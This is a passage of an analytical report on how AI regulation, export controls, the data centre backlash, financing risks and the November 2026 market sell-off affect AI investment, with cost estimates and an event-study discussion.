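| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Generators already on the market before August must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
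| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts, originally due in August 2027 |

The EU requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how the models work, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that the EU has set out in published rules and that the US government improvised in June.

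The EU's postponement helps companies that weren't ready, but those that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money at least 16 months earlier than they had to. More companies may therefore wait to see whether the next EU deadline holds.

### Does the AI Act explain Europe's lower investment?

A country can have much less AI investment than the United States even without a domestic law like the EU's AI Act. Britain, which is outside the EU and has no equivalent law, had $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, so American investment was roughly three times as large relative to the economy. The comparison is imperfect because British companies must follow the Act when they sell to EU customers.

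The gap is also older than the Act. American technology companies were already much larger, and American venture capital funds much richer, before the Commission proposed it in 2021. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, while the United States raised 52%. European savers keep more of their money in bank deposits than Americans do, and banks rarely lend to young companies that have no profits or property.

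The AI Act is an especially poor explanation for a shortage of data centres in Europe, because it applies to models and systems that companies offer there, wherever they trained them. A lab that serves Europe must comply whether it builds in Texas or Frankfurt, so the Act gives it little reason to prefer Texas.

Electricity prices depend on location. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much as American ones. If American industry pays about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a European site pays at least 8 cents more. For a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power, that adds about $700 million a year. France, which has plenty of nuclear power, announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in February 2025, six months after the EU's AI Act came into force. Some of those projects may never happen, but the Act didn't stop investors from planning them.

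Market size also affects investment. The EU has about 450 million people, but a start-up that expands from one member country to another faces a new language and different tax, employment and company laws. It usually grows more slowly than an American company that can sell to the whole country at once.

Regulation is still part of the explanation for start-ups. Draghi criticised the burden that EU technology rules place on small companies, and research on the GDPR found that venture funding fell most for young companies that rely on data. Privacy rules have also delayed AI products. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns, and launched it in March 2025. The AI Act may have similar effects as enforcement grows, but the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. The claim that regulation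 holds back investment is weak for data centres and for the gap so far, but more plausible for future start-ups.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The effects of chip export controls are better documented, because Nvidia had to report their cost in its accounts. The United States first restricted the sale of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions that met the limits, and the government banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the even weaker H20, which it could sell in China without a licence until April 2025.

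Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s. It first expected to lose $5.5 billion on them, but it could reuse some of the materials and wrote off $4.5 billion instead. It also couldn't deliver $2.5 billion of orders that quarter, and it expected to miss about $8 billion of sales in the next one. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. A company that makes a product for one market risks losses like these if a government closes that market.

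Nvidia's revenue still grew despite the loss, from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the write-off to $57.0 billion two quarters later, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. The same rule would have done far more damage if demand had been weaker. National security benefits, which don't appear in Nvidia's accounts, may also have justified some of the harm.

Lifting the restriction didn't bring the sales back. The US government said in July 2025 that it would grant licences, then asked for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 in return for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. By late February Nvidia had still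 earned nothing from these sales and had left Chinese data centres out of its forecast. Nvidia now needs permission from both governments, and Chinese customers have good reason to buy from domestic suppliers because the US government can't cut off that supply.

Export rules also affect data centres in other countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule that would have sorted the world into three groups with different access to American chips. It did so days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists very different possible replacements, including stricter licensing for the whole world and controls aimed only at places such as Southeast Asia. A developer planning a data centre in Malaysia couldn't know whether it could get the chips to fill it. Anthropic faces a similar risk with its customers,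 because future rules could stop it from serving people and companies linked to China, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

### Compliance is cheap compared with a lost market

The first two rows below come from work for the European Commission in 2021, before the EU added its rules on general-purpose models. The figure for the withdrawn models is the rough estimate given earlier.

| Rule or event | Cost | What it covers |
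|---|---|---|
| EU rules for one high-risk system | €9,000–14,500 | Compliance and checks for a system worth €170,000 |
| EU quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | Setting it up once, for a company that has none |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn for 19 days | $120–490 million | Lost revenue, if they made up 5–20% of sales |
| H20 licence requirement | $4.5 billion | Chips and materials written off |
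| H20 licence requirement | About $10.5 billion | Missed sales over two quarters |

The rows measure different things. Lost revenue is larger than lost profit, and the last two rows overlap because Nvidia could have sold some of the chips it wrote off. But the amounts differ so much that adjusting for these problems is unlikely to change their order. Even if Anthropic employed 200 compliance staff at $500,000 each, the total would be $100 million a year, which the company earns in about 13 hours.

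A quality management system costing €330,000 would use up about a sixth of the money of a start-up that had raised €2 million, before the company had sold anything. A rule whose cost is trivial for the labs that rent most of the computing capacity can therefore still reduce the number of new companies.

Mandatory reviews can cost a lab more than occasional blocks. In the example of a model that earns an extra $500 million a month, a 19-day block costs about $320 million. A 30-day review costs $500 million for every model it delays, and the 90-day review in the May draft would have cost $1.5 billion. A lab that released several models a year would lose more to routine reviews than Anthropic probably lost in June. Reviews become the cheaper option if they run alongside the lab's own testing, or if passing one protects the model from a sudden withdrawal later. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the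 government before launch, but those tests didn't protect it from a sudden withdrawal.

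## How weak oversight of AI could reduce investment

Weak oversight could reduce AI investment in four ways. Residents could turn against data centres that leave them with costs. An accident could make governments restrict AI suddenly. Customers and insurers could become wary. Hidden debts could build up until lenders panic. So far, only the backlash against data centres has clearly delayed projects. The other three are mostly predictions, though there are some early signs of each.

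### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

American opposition to data centres rose from 42% to more than 70% in one year, according to a poll cited in *Vilifying Data Centers is Silly* (Newman, 2026). In August, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) listed the main complaints as electricity bills, water use, giant warehouse-like buildings and fear that AI will eliminate jobs.

Household electricity rates have risen 33% since 2019, according to Utility Dive (2026). Most of that was general inflation. After adjusting for it, the average price for all customers is only 3% higher than in 2019.

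A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, mostly for power lines, and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another billion kilowatt-hours at the same rate as everyone else, that figure falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility also has to spend $200 million a year on new lines for the data centre, it rises to 10.9 cents, and households pay part of the increase.

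Until recently the first effect was stronger. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that a doubling of data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%. Developers prefer places where power is already cheap, which could make a simple comparison of states misleading. The study corrects for this, as EPRI's summary, *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), explains. EPRI is a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities, which profit from selling more power.

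But the study covers 2015 to 2024, when the grid had more spare capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) also found that growing demand had coincided with lower prices, but warned that the past may be a poor guide, using the example of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's capacity prices, which power plants receive for being available, have risen recently, and E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) links part of that rise to growing demand, mainly from data centres. The E3 report also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

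In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced projects, a total of 38.9 GW by 2030. The last column applies the results to a household that uses 1,100 kilowatt-hours a month.

| Case | Increase per kilowatt-hour | Increase per month |
|---|---|---|
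| Main case | 1.64 cents | $18 |
| New gas plants allowed near the data centres | 0.92 cents | $10 |
| Data centres don't share the cost of transmission lines | 1.87 cents | $21 |

These figures are probably too high, since many announced projects will never open. About $12 of the $18 increase comes from higher wholesale prices, because data centres compete with everyone else for the same electricity, and about $6 comes from transmission charges. Making data centres pay for their own grid connections, as politicians often promise, would therefore remove at most a third of the increase. Allowing power plants near the data centres would reduce it more.

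Residents who blamed data centres for their bills up to 2024 were mostly wrong, except in a few regions, but the case that data centres will raise bills in future is stronger.

### Water, taxes, jobs and secrecy

US data centres use too little water to be a serious concern nationally. They directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day, and their share would still be tiny if that figure has tripled since. But one large site can strain the supply of a small town in a dry region, and some cooling systems that save water use more electricity.

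Tax breaks for data centres are large. Virginia gave up about $930 million of revenue through its exemption in the 2023 fiscal year. The actual loss depends on how many of the data centres would have come without it. Towns can gain even when the state does not, because a data centre that pays no sales tax on its servers may still pay local property tax. The mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, expects a data centre to lower local taxes, as Pfeiffer, Larson and Yu (2026) report in *The case for data centers*.

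Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) points out that data centres employ very few people for the land and power they use, and that opposition seems fiercest in lower-income communities. The complaint about jobs is accurate, since construction brings work for a year or two but a finished site needs few staff.

Secrecy made the other complaints harder to answer. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that concerns escalate when the public has no reliable information about a project's effects. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents who already faced a high risk of cancer feared pollution from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. A community group began its own air monitoring, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued the company. Public monitoring from the start would have confirmed or eased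 the residents' fears.

### Would earlier rules have prevented the backlash?

By April 2026, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had made public promises about the effects of their data centres, including Microsoft's pledge not to raise electricity prices. *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) objects that residents can't check such promises and that Amazon's cloud division and Google had made no equivalent ones. It proposes turning the promises into enforceable minimum standards for all companies.

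Companies have their own reasons to treat neighbours well, since a county can refuse a permit if residents are angry. However, a developer that cuts corners keeps all the savings but makes residents angry at every other developer in the state too. A standard that binds all developers addresses this problem, and careful companies may gain the most from it.

Pennsylvania's House of Representatives voted 134 to 68 in June to put the governor's standards for data centres into law, but the Senate didn't act, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In a July poll, 74% of the state's voters opposed an AI data centre in their community. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro imposed stricter requirements by executive order and attacked "predatory developers". He had earlier boasted about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion in the state.

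Ohio is a better test because it acted earlier. In July 2025 its regulators approved terms requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. This protects other customers if a data centre fails or turns out smaller than planned. A year later, both candidates for governor still favoured some kind of pause on data centres, so protecting households from one cost wasn't enough to keep the issue out of the campaign. Stronger rules might have worked better, because the terms covered only one utility and wholesale prices were rising anyway in PJM, the regional electricity market Ohio belongs to.

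Some of the opposition has little to do with local costs. In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Garimella (2026) notes that about 70% of both parties' voters oppose data centres, whether or not they live near one. Garimella thinks the facts about bills mostly favour the industry, but that people distrust the companies and can't see how AI benefits them. Offering a town more money can then make residents more suspicious. Rules on power lines would not address the concerns of someone who opposes data centres because they expect AI to take their job.

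Earlier rules on bills, pollution and disclosure would therefore probably have reduced the backlash, especially near the worst sites, but they wouldn't have prevented it. The damage so far is modest, since restrictions may delay roughly 1 to 3.4 GW of the 33.8 GW due in 2027. VandeHei and Allen fear that a shortage of data centres could hold back AI and lead investors to lose faith in the whole boom. In August, few investors seemed worried, and many treated the opposition as a problem that community education would fix, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026).

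### An accident that brings sudden restrictions

A serious accident could make governments act before they understand what went wrong. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that speakers at a June conference in Dublin discussed three kinds of event that might cause this. The first was a cyberattack. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said new models were reducing the time, money and expertise needed for an attack. The second was harm to children, for which Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has "very low tolerance". The third was a failure in a bank or public service that made people lose confidence in the institution.

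Simon MacDougall, who led the discussion, said that the response to an accident can depend on timing, public pressure and media coverage as well as the accident's size, and that several smaller shocks can combine. This makes the risk hard for an investor to price. A company can estimate the damage its own model might do, but it can't easily predict which story will anger the public or whether a rival will be responsible.

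Governments have already imposed sudden restrictions on a small scale. In June, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days over a security concern, though there had been no known disaster. An accident with many victims would probably bring a broader and longer response. But no AI accident has yet led to such a response, and the cases of gene therapy and driverless cars suggest that regulators sometimes restrict only the companies or methods involved.

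None of the speakers in Dublin put a probability on such an event, and there is no record of past disasters to calculate one from. Investors can still estimate how much a preventive rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose a data centre is worth 130 under today's rules and 80 if an accident leads to harsh ones. A safety rule that takes 2 off its value is worthwhile for the owner if it lowers the chance of harsh rules by more than four percentage points. If only half of serious accidents lead to harsh rules, it has to lower the chance of an accident by more than eight points.

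If the chance of a serious accident is 3% each year, the chance of at least one over nine years (three to build the site and six to use its first servers) is about 24%. The rule would have to prevent a third of all accidents to pay for itself through the data centre's value alone, which is a lot to expect of one rule. It could still be a good rule because it would protect people, but its supporters can't assume it would also benefit investors.

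Regulators may also guard against the wrong accident. The June executive order uses tests of hacking ability to decide which models the government should review, so a chatbot that harmed teenagers could easily go unreviewed. Strait noted that harms to children are hard to prove, and that governments needed whistleblowers and internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media. Requiring companies to report incidents depends less on foresight than banning particular designs, because reports help officials discover risks nobody expected.

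Delaying AI also has an economic cost. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a Bank of England estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. At that rate, falling a year behind would cost an economy the size of America's about $30 billion to $60 billion a year. To justify that cost, the delay would have to lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by 30 to 60 percentage points. The risk of such an accident could justify a short review of a few powerful models much more easily than a general slowdown. Faster development can also improve safety, for instance when a new model finds security flaws before attackers do.

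### Customers, courts and insurers

If customers don't trust AI, they may buy less of it, and AI labs will rent fewer data centres. Some customers have become more careful. Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineering staff from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, expense and productivity, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. Other companies are moving work from the most expensive models to cheaper open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

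Most of this caution seems to be about money, though, and better oversight wouldn't make the tools cheaper. A company that switches to an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, so a lab may lose revenue while demand for computing continues. Distrust may have held back some customers, but Anthropic's annualised sales still grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026.

Insurers' decisions are slightly better evidence. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Other insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, began to sell cover for losses caused by chatbot errors.

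Insurers can usually handle accidents that happen to one customer at a time. AI is harder to insure because thousands of customers may use the same model, and one flaw could lead them all to file claims at once. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on. Compulsory incident reports could help with the missing data, but not with the risk of simultaneous claims. So far there is little sign that excluding AI from insurance policies has stopped companies from adopting it, but the exclusions may leave businesses with a risk that few have noticed.

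Opponents of new rules reply that existing law already makes companies pay for harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about a refund. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over pirated books. Neither case relied on a law written for AI. Insurers' worries also support this argument, because insurers would have no reason to exclude AI claims that they expected courts to reject.

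But the threat of a lawsuit works only if the company can pay. Suppose a $300 million precaution would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. The owners of a lab worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces their expected losses by only $200 million, and they have a reason to skip it. The problem is much smaller for Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November. Liability is therefore a weaker substitute for oversight at small labs, which new rules would also burden most.

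### Debts that outsiders can't see

Weak financial oversight could reduce AI investment even if the technology works well. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one part of the system is increasingly likely to spread to others.

According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. This borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, which would make investment more expensive for everyone else.

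Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Ramzanali warns that a problem at one of the largest AI, cloud and chip companies could quickly spread to the rest because they own parts of one another.

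Hidden debts can hurt sound companies as well. Suppose lenders learn that one of ten neoclouds will fail and repay nothing, but they don't know which. To earn 5% on average, they have to charge all ten almost 17%. If lenders could see each company's debts, they could still lend to the nine sound ones at 5%. Disclosure rules would then increase investment, because the missing information raises the cost of borrowing.

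Ramzanali argues that an AI crash could stay mostly within its industry, like the dotcom crash, or spread through the whole economy, like the 2008 financial crisis. Private credit funds make a wider crash more likely because they lend money belonging to pension savers and people with life insurance. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a fall as severe as the dotcom crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

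Lawmakers tend to drop complicated reforms in the rush after a crash, so he wants Congress to prepare now. His proposals include limiting circular investments and opaque debt, prosecuting fraud, and creating a public cloud service from data centres that failed companies leave behind. He also wants to separate companies that develop AI models from companies that own data centres. The limits on opaque debt address a clear weakness. Separation would be much riskier for investment, because Alphabet and others build data centres partly for their own models.

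The danger is easy to overstate. The Bank found that recent losses on AI shares had done little damage in other markets and that British banks were resilient. Hyperscalers have other profitable businesses that could support AI spending for years, though their free cash flow has fallen sharply. Ramzanali's March paper compares the industry's spending with 2025 revenue of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times its 2025 figure.

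### Did deregulation inflate a bubble?

*The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) argues that looser technology rules encouraged investors to overvalue AI companies. The argument relies on a comparison with banking. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech that significant deregulation came before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the 2008 crisis.

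A list of crashes that followed deregulation leaves out the times when governments loosened rules and no crash followed, as with American airlines and trucking around 1980, so it can't show how often deregulation is harmless. The comparison with AI is also flawed because there was little to deregulate. Sinha accepts that the United States had no significant federal rules on AI apart from a 2023 executive order. The boom was already under way when President Biden signed it.

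Banking rules may have contributed to today's hidden debts. After 2008, governments made it more expensive for banks to hold risky loans, and private credit funds took over some of that lending. If the rules did contribute, the problem is that these funds are supervised more lightly than banks, and stricter rules on AI models would not change that.

### Could building limits prevent a glut?

AI companies could lose a great deal of money by building too much. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending might be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, but forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion of data centre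 revenue over that period.

Comparing $7 trillion of spending with $3.6 trillion of revenue is slightly misleading, because servers bought in 2030 will still generate revenue in 2035. Gartner calculates that owners would need $8.5 trillion by 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Gartner doesn't expect them to reach that return before the end of 2032. It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will have stopped operating independently by 2030.

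Gartner's forecast that customers worldwide will spend $66 billion in 2027 on rented computing designed for AI may be too low. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $70 billion on computing in the next 12 months. The two figures may not count the same things, but it seems unlikely that the whole market would be smaller than one customer's spending.

If Gartner is right, limits on building could help the industry. MacCarthy and Klaus report that the analyst Paul Kedrosky argues the backlash might "save them from themselves". They give the example of an industry that can support 100 new data centres but plans 1,000. Each company keeps building because none wants to stop first and lose customers to its rivals. A limit on all of them would end the race, much as Parliament could have ended the race to build British railways in the 1840s.

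The actual restrictions are too small for this. If required revenue rises in line with spending, Gartner's $3.6 trillion would support only about 42% of the $7 trillion. Restrictions would therefore have to stop more than half of all planned building, but they may delay at most about 10% of the capacity due in 2027. A pause also doesn't cancel a project, and capacity that opens a year late could arrive just as demand weakens.

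Limits could cause the crash they are meant to prevent. Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* argues that slower construction costs AI companies revenue. A neocloud that can't open its site still owes interest, and if it defaults, lenders may become less willing to fund other neoclouds.

A pause also stops projects based on where they are and when they need permits, regardless of how likely they are to fail. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, warned of overspending by at least $100 billion on power for AI and suggested that those who hope to benefit should carry the risk. AEP Ohio applied this approach by requiring developers to commit to paying for most of the power they reserved, after which requests to connect fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so the drop overstates how much building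 the terms prevented. But developers decided which projects to give up, and they had good reason to keep the ones with real customers.

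## What the share price fall of November 2026 shows

On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion in market value. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the sell-off to fear that Democrats would crack down on AI and data centres. If that is right, the fall shows how much investors think regulation could cost the industry. But AI shares had been falling for weeks before the elections, and shares in several of the largest AI companies rose the day after the vote.

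### How an event study works

An event study estimates the effect of news from how prices move when it arrives. For each share, the researcher calculates an abnormal return, the part of the price change that the wider market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, often about a year of daily prices. If a share has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero, and the market falls 2%, the share would normally fall 3%. If the share falls 8% instead, its abnormal return is −5%.

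A share price change shows the full effect of news only if the news is a surprise and its date is known. Suppose one party's victory would make chip shares worth 10% less, and investors already think it 70% likely. The shares will have fallen by about 7% before the vote, so the victory will lower the price by only about 3% more. A researcher who looked only at the day after the vote would miss most of the effect.

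There must also be no other large news at the same time. A fairly clean case came on 4 December, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, one of SoftBank's main investments, was falling behind its revenue targets. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo that day and finished down 7%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). That is a drop of about 19% within one session after the report.

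The effect of the November elections is much harder to isolate. Voters decided on Congress, governors and local measures on the same day, and investors had probably expected some of the results more than others. The normal return is also hard to estimate. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 12%. If chip shares have a β of 1.5, they would normally have fallen about 8% given the Nasdaq's fall, which leaves an abnormal return of about −4%. But AI companies make up much of the Nasdaq, so if the election caused the whole market's fall, this calculation removes most of the election's effect.

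### From the October record to the sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). AI shares then weakened, and on 22 October they pulled the index down 2.6%, as ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) recorded. By election day the index had lost 8.1%, about two thirds of its total loss by 5 November.

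| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Change since 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October (record) | 27,600 | |
| 3 November (election day) | 25,372 | −8.1% |
| 4 November | 25,737 | −6.8% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | −11.9% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | −8.9% |
| 19 November | 23,879 | −13.5% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | −12.6% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | −10.1% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | −12.4% |

On 4 November investors knew that Democrats had won both houses of Congress and several governorships, including Texas. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) attributed the rally to relief that the result was clear and to a sharp fall in oil prices. Shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rose, but shares in companies that build or supply data centres fell. Vistra,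 a Texas power company, lost 14% and Vertiv, which makes cooling and electrical equipment, lost 13%.

The selling spread to Asia overnight. South Korea's main index fell 5.3%, and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, lost 15%. The Nasdaq was down only 1.1% shortly after US trading opened on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). It closed with its largest one-day fall since April 2025.

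### What each explanation predicts

Investors may have feared that states would block new data centres, or they may have doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending. Either concern would lower many of the same share prices.

| Companies | Fear of building restrictions | Doubt about AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of chips and equipment | Fall, because customers can't build as many sites | Fall, because customers order less |
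| Neoclouds | Fall if they need new sites to grow, though sites already running become more valuable | Fall a lot, because they still owe interest if customers leave |
| Power companies | Fall, mostly in states that may pause building | Fall in every state with many data centres |
| Hyperscalers | Fall little or rise, because they spend less and their existing sites become scarcer | Fall, because they have committed money to equipment that may not pay |

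The hyperscalers are the best test because the two explanations predict different results for them. The 4 December sell-off also helps distinguish between the explanations, because it followed bad news about AI revenue and had no obvious link to building restrictions. The figures for that day come mainly from 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

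| | 4 November | 5 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −2.4% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −3.1% | −12% | −6.4% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9% | −7.8% |
| AMD | +1.0% | −17% | −8.0% |
| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −10% | −12% (an hour before the close) |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | −1.7% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | Down more than 2% |

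The first day's price moves fit a fear of building restrictions much better than a loss of faith in AI revenue. Microsoft rose 6.7%, which would be unlikely if investors had just lost faith in that revenue. The Straits Times reported that investors expected slower building to ease the demands on large technology companies' cash but hurt the operators and suppliers that depend on rapid growth.

But the hyperscalers' gains are weaker evidence than they look. Apple rose 5.3% that day, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*, though it spends far less on data centres than Meta, which rose only 1.4%. If slower building were the main reason for the gains, Meta should have risen more than Apple. General relief about the election probably lifted most large companies. The losses at Vertiv, Vistra and the data centre operators are stronger evidence, because these companies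 fell on a day when most shares rose.

The hyperscalers also fell on 5 November, as they did after the OpenAI news in December. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet lost on average about half as much as the Nasdaq on 5 November, but about as much as the Nasdaq on 4 December. Over 4 and 5 November together, Amazon gained about 4%, Microsoft 3% and Alphabet 1%, while the chip index lost 15% and CoreWeave 19%. The two days combined therefore still look more like fear of building restrictions than doubt about revenue, but the fall on 5 November alone could reflect either.

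The December comparison also has problems. Nvidia was late in filing its quarterly report, and senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day before about chips that ended up in China. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, which was a particular reason for its shares to fall.

Power companies' share prices don't settle the question either. Vistra's 14% fall is consistent with investors fearing a pause in Texas. On 5 November, Constellation Energy, which owns nuclear plants in several other states, fell only 2.5%, while GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, fell 7.4%. But a company with running power plants can sell to other customers, while a turbine maker depends on new plants being built, so a slowdown would hurt it more whatever the cause.

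### Why most of the fall came a day late

Share prices usually respond to important news within minutes. The election results were public before trading opened on 4 November, yet the Nasdaq rose that day and most of its fall came more than 24 hours later.

The market's reaction was less delayed than it seems. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, pointed out that the risk to AI was already visible in parts of the market on Wednesday. Shares in the companies most exposed to a pause fell at once, while large chipmakers and shares generally fell later.

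Investors may also have needed time to work out what the election results meant. Control of Congress was simple to understand, and many investors welcomed a divided government. The effect on data centres depended on which governors had won, what each had promised and how much capacity was planned in each state. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on Wednesday that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Falling prices can also force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell, which pushes prices down further without new information.

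Other news arrived during the same two days, however:

- Qualcomm and Arm fell about 11% during trading on 5 November after weak results from technology companies. This may have hurt other chip shares, but it can't explain AMD's 17% fall, because AMD had just forecast faster growth for 2027 on strong data centre sales.
- US crude oil fell 7.7% on 4 November, as investors bet that a Democratic Congress would hasten the end of the war with Iran, and rose again the next day. Cheaper oil tends to help most companies, so it helps explain why the whole market rose and then fell. It doesn't explain why Vertiv fell 13% while Microsoft rose.
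- Tesla fell as much as 10% on 5 November. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent heavily on Republican candidates, and investors feared investigations. Tesla's fall added to the Nasdaq's loss for reasons that had little to do with data centres.
- Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some projects run by Nebius, IREN and another developer, Nscale. Nebius lost 15% that day and IREN more than 14%.

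When markets react slowly, researchers often measure the price change over several days, but the result depends on how many days they choose. Measured from election day, the Nasdaq gained 1.4% over one trading day, lost 4.2% over two and lost 0.9% over eight. With so much other news, nobody can say which of these changes is the effect of the vote.

### Neoclouds were already in trouble

CoreWeave's shares had already fallen sharply before the election, though neoclouds like it are often the first example people give of companies hurt by the vote. CoreWeave and Nebius shares lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If CoreWeave lost exactly half, it had fallen about 38% before the election, and the rest of the loss came in the two days afterwards. Investors had worried about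 neoclouds' ability to borrow since interest rates rose in late summer, and on 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of almost 12.7% a year.

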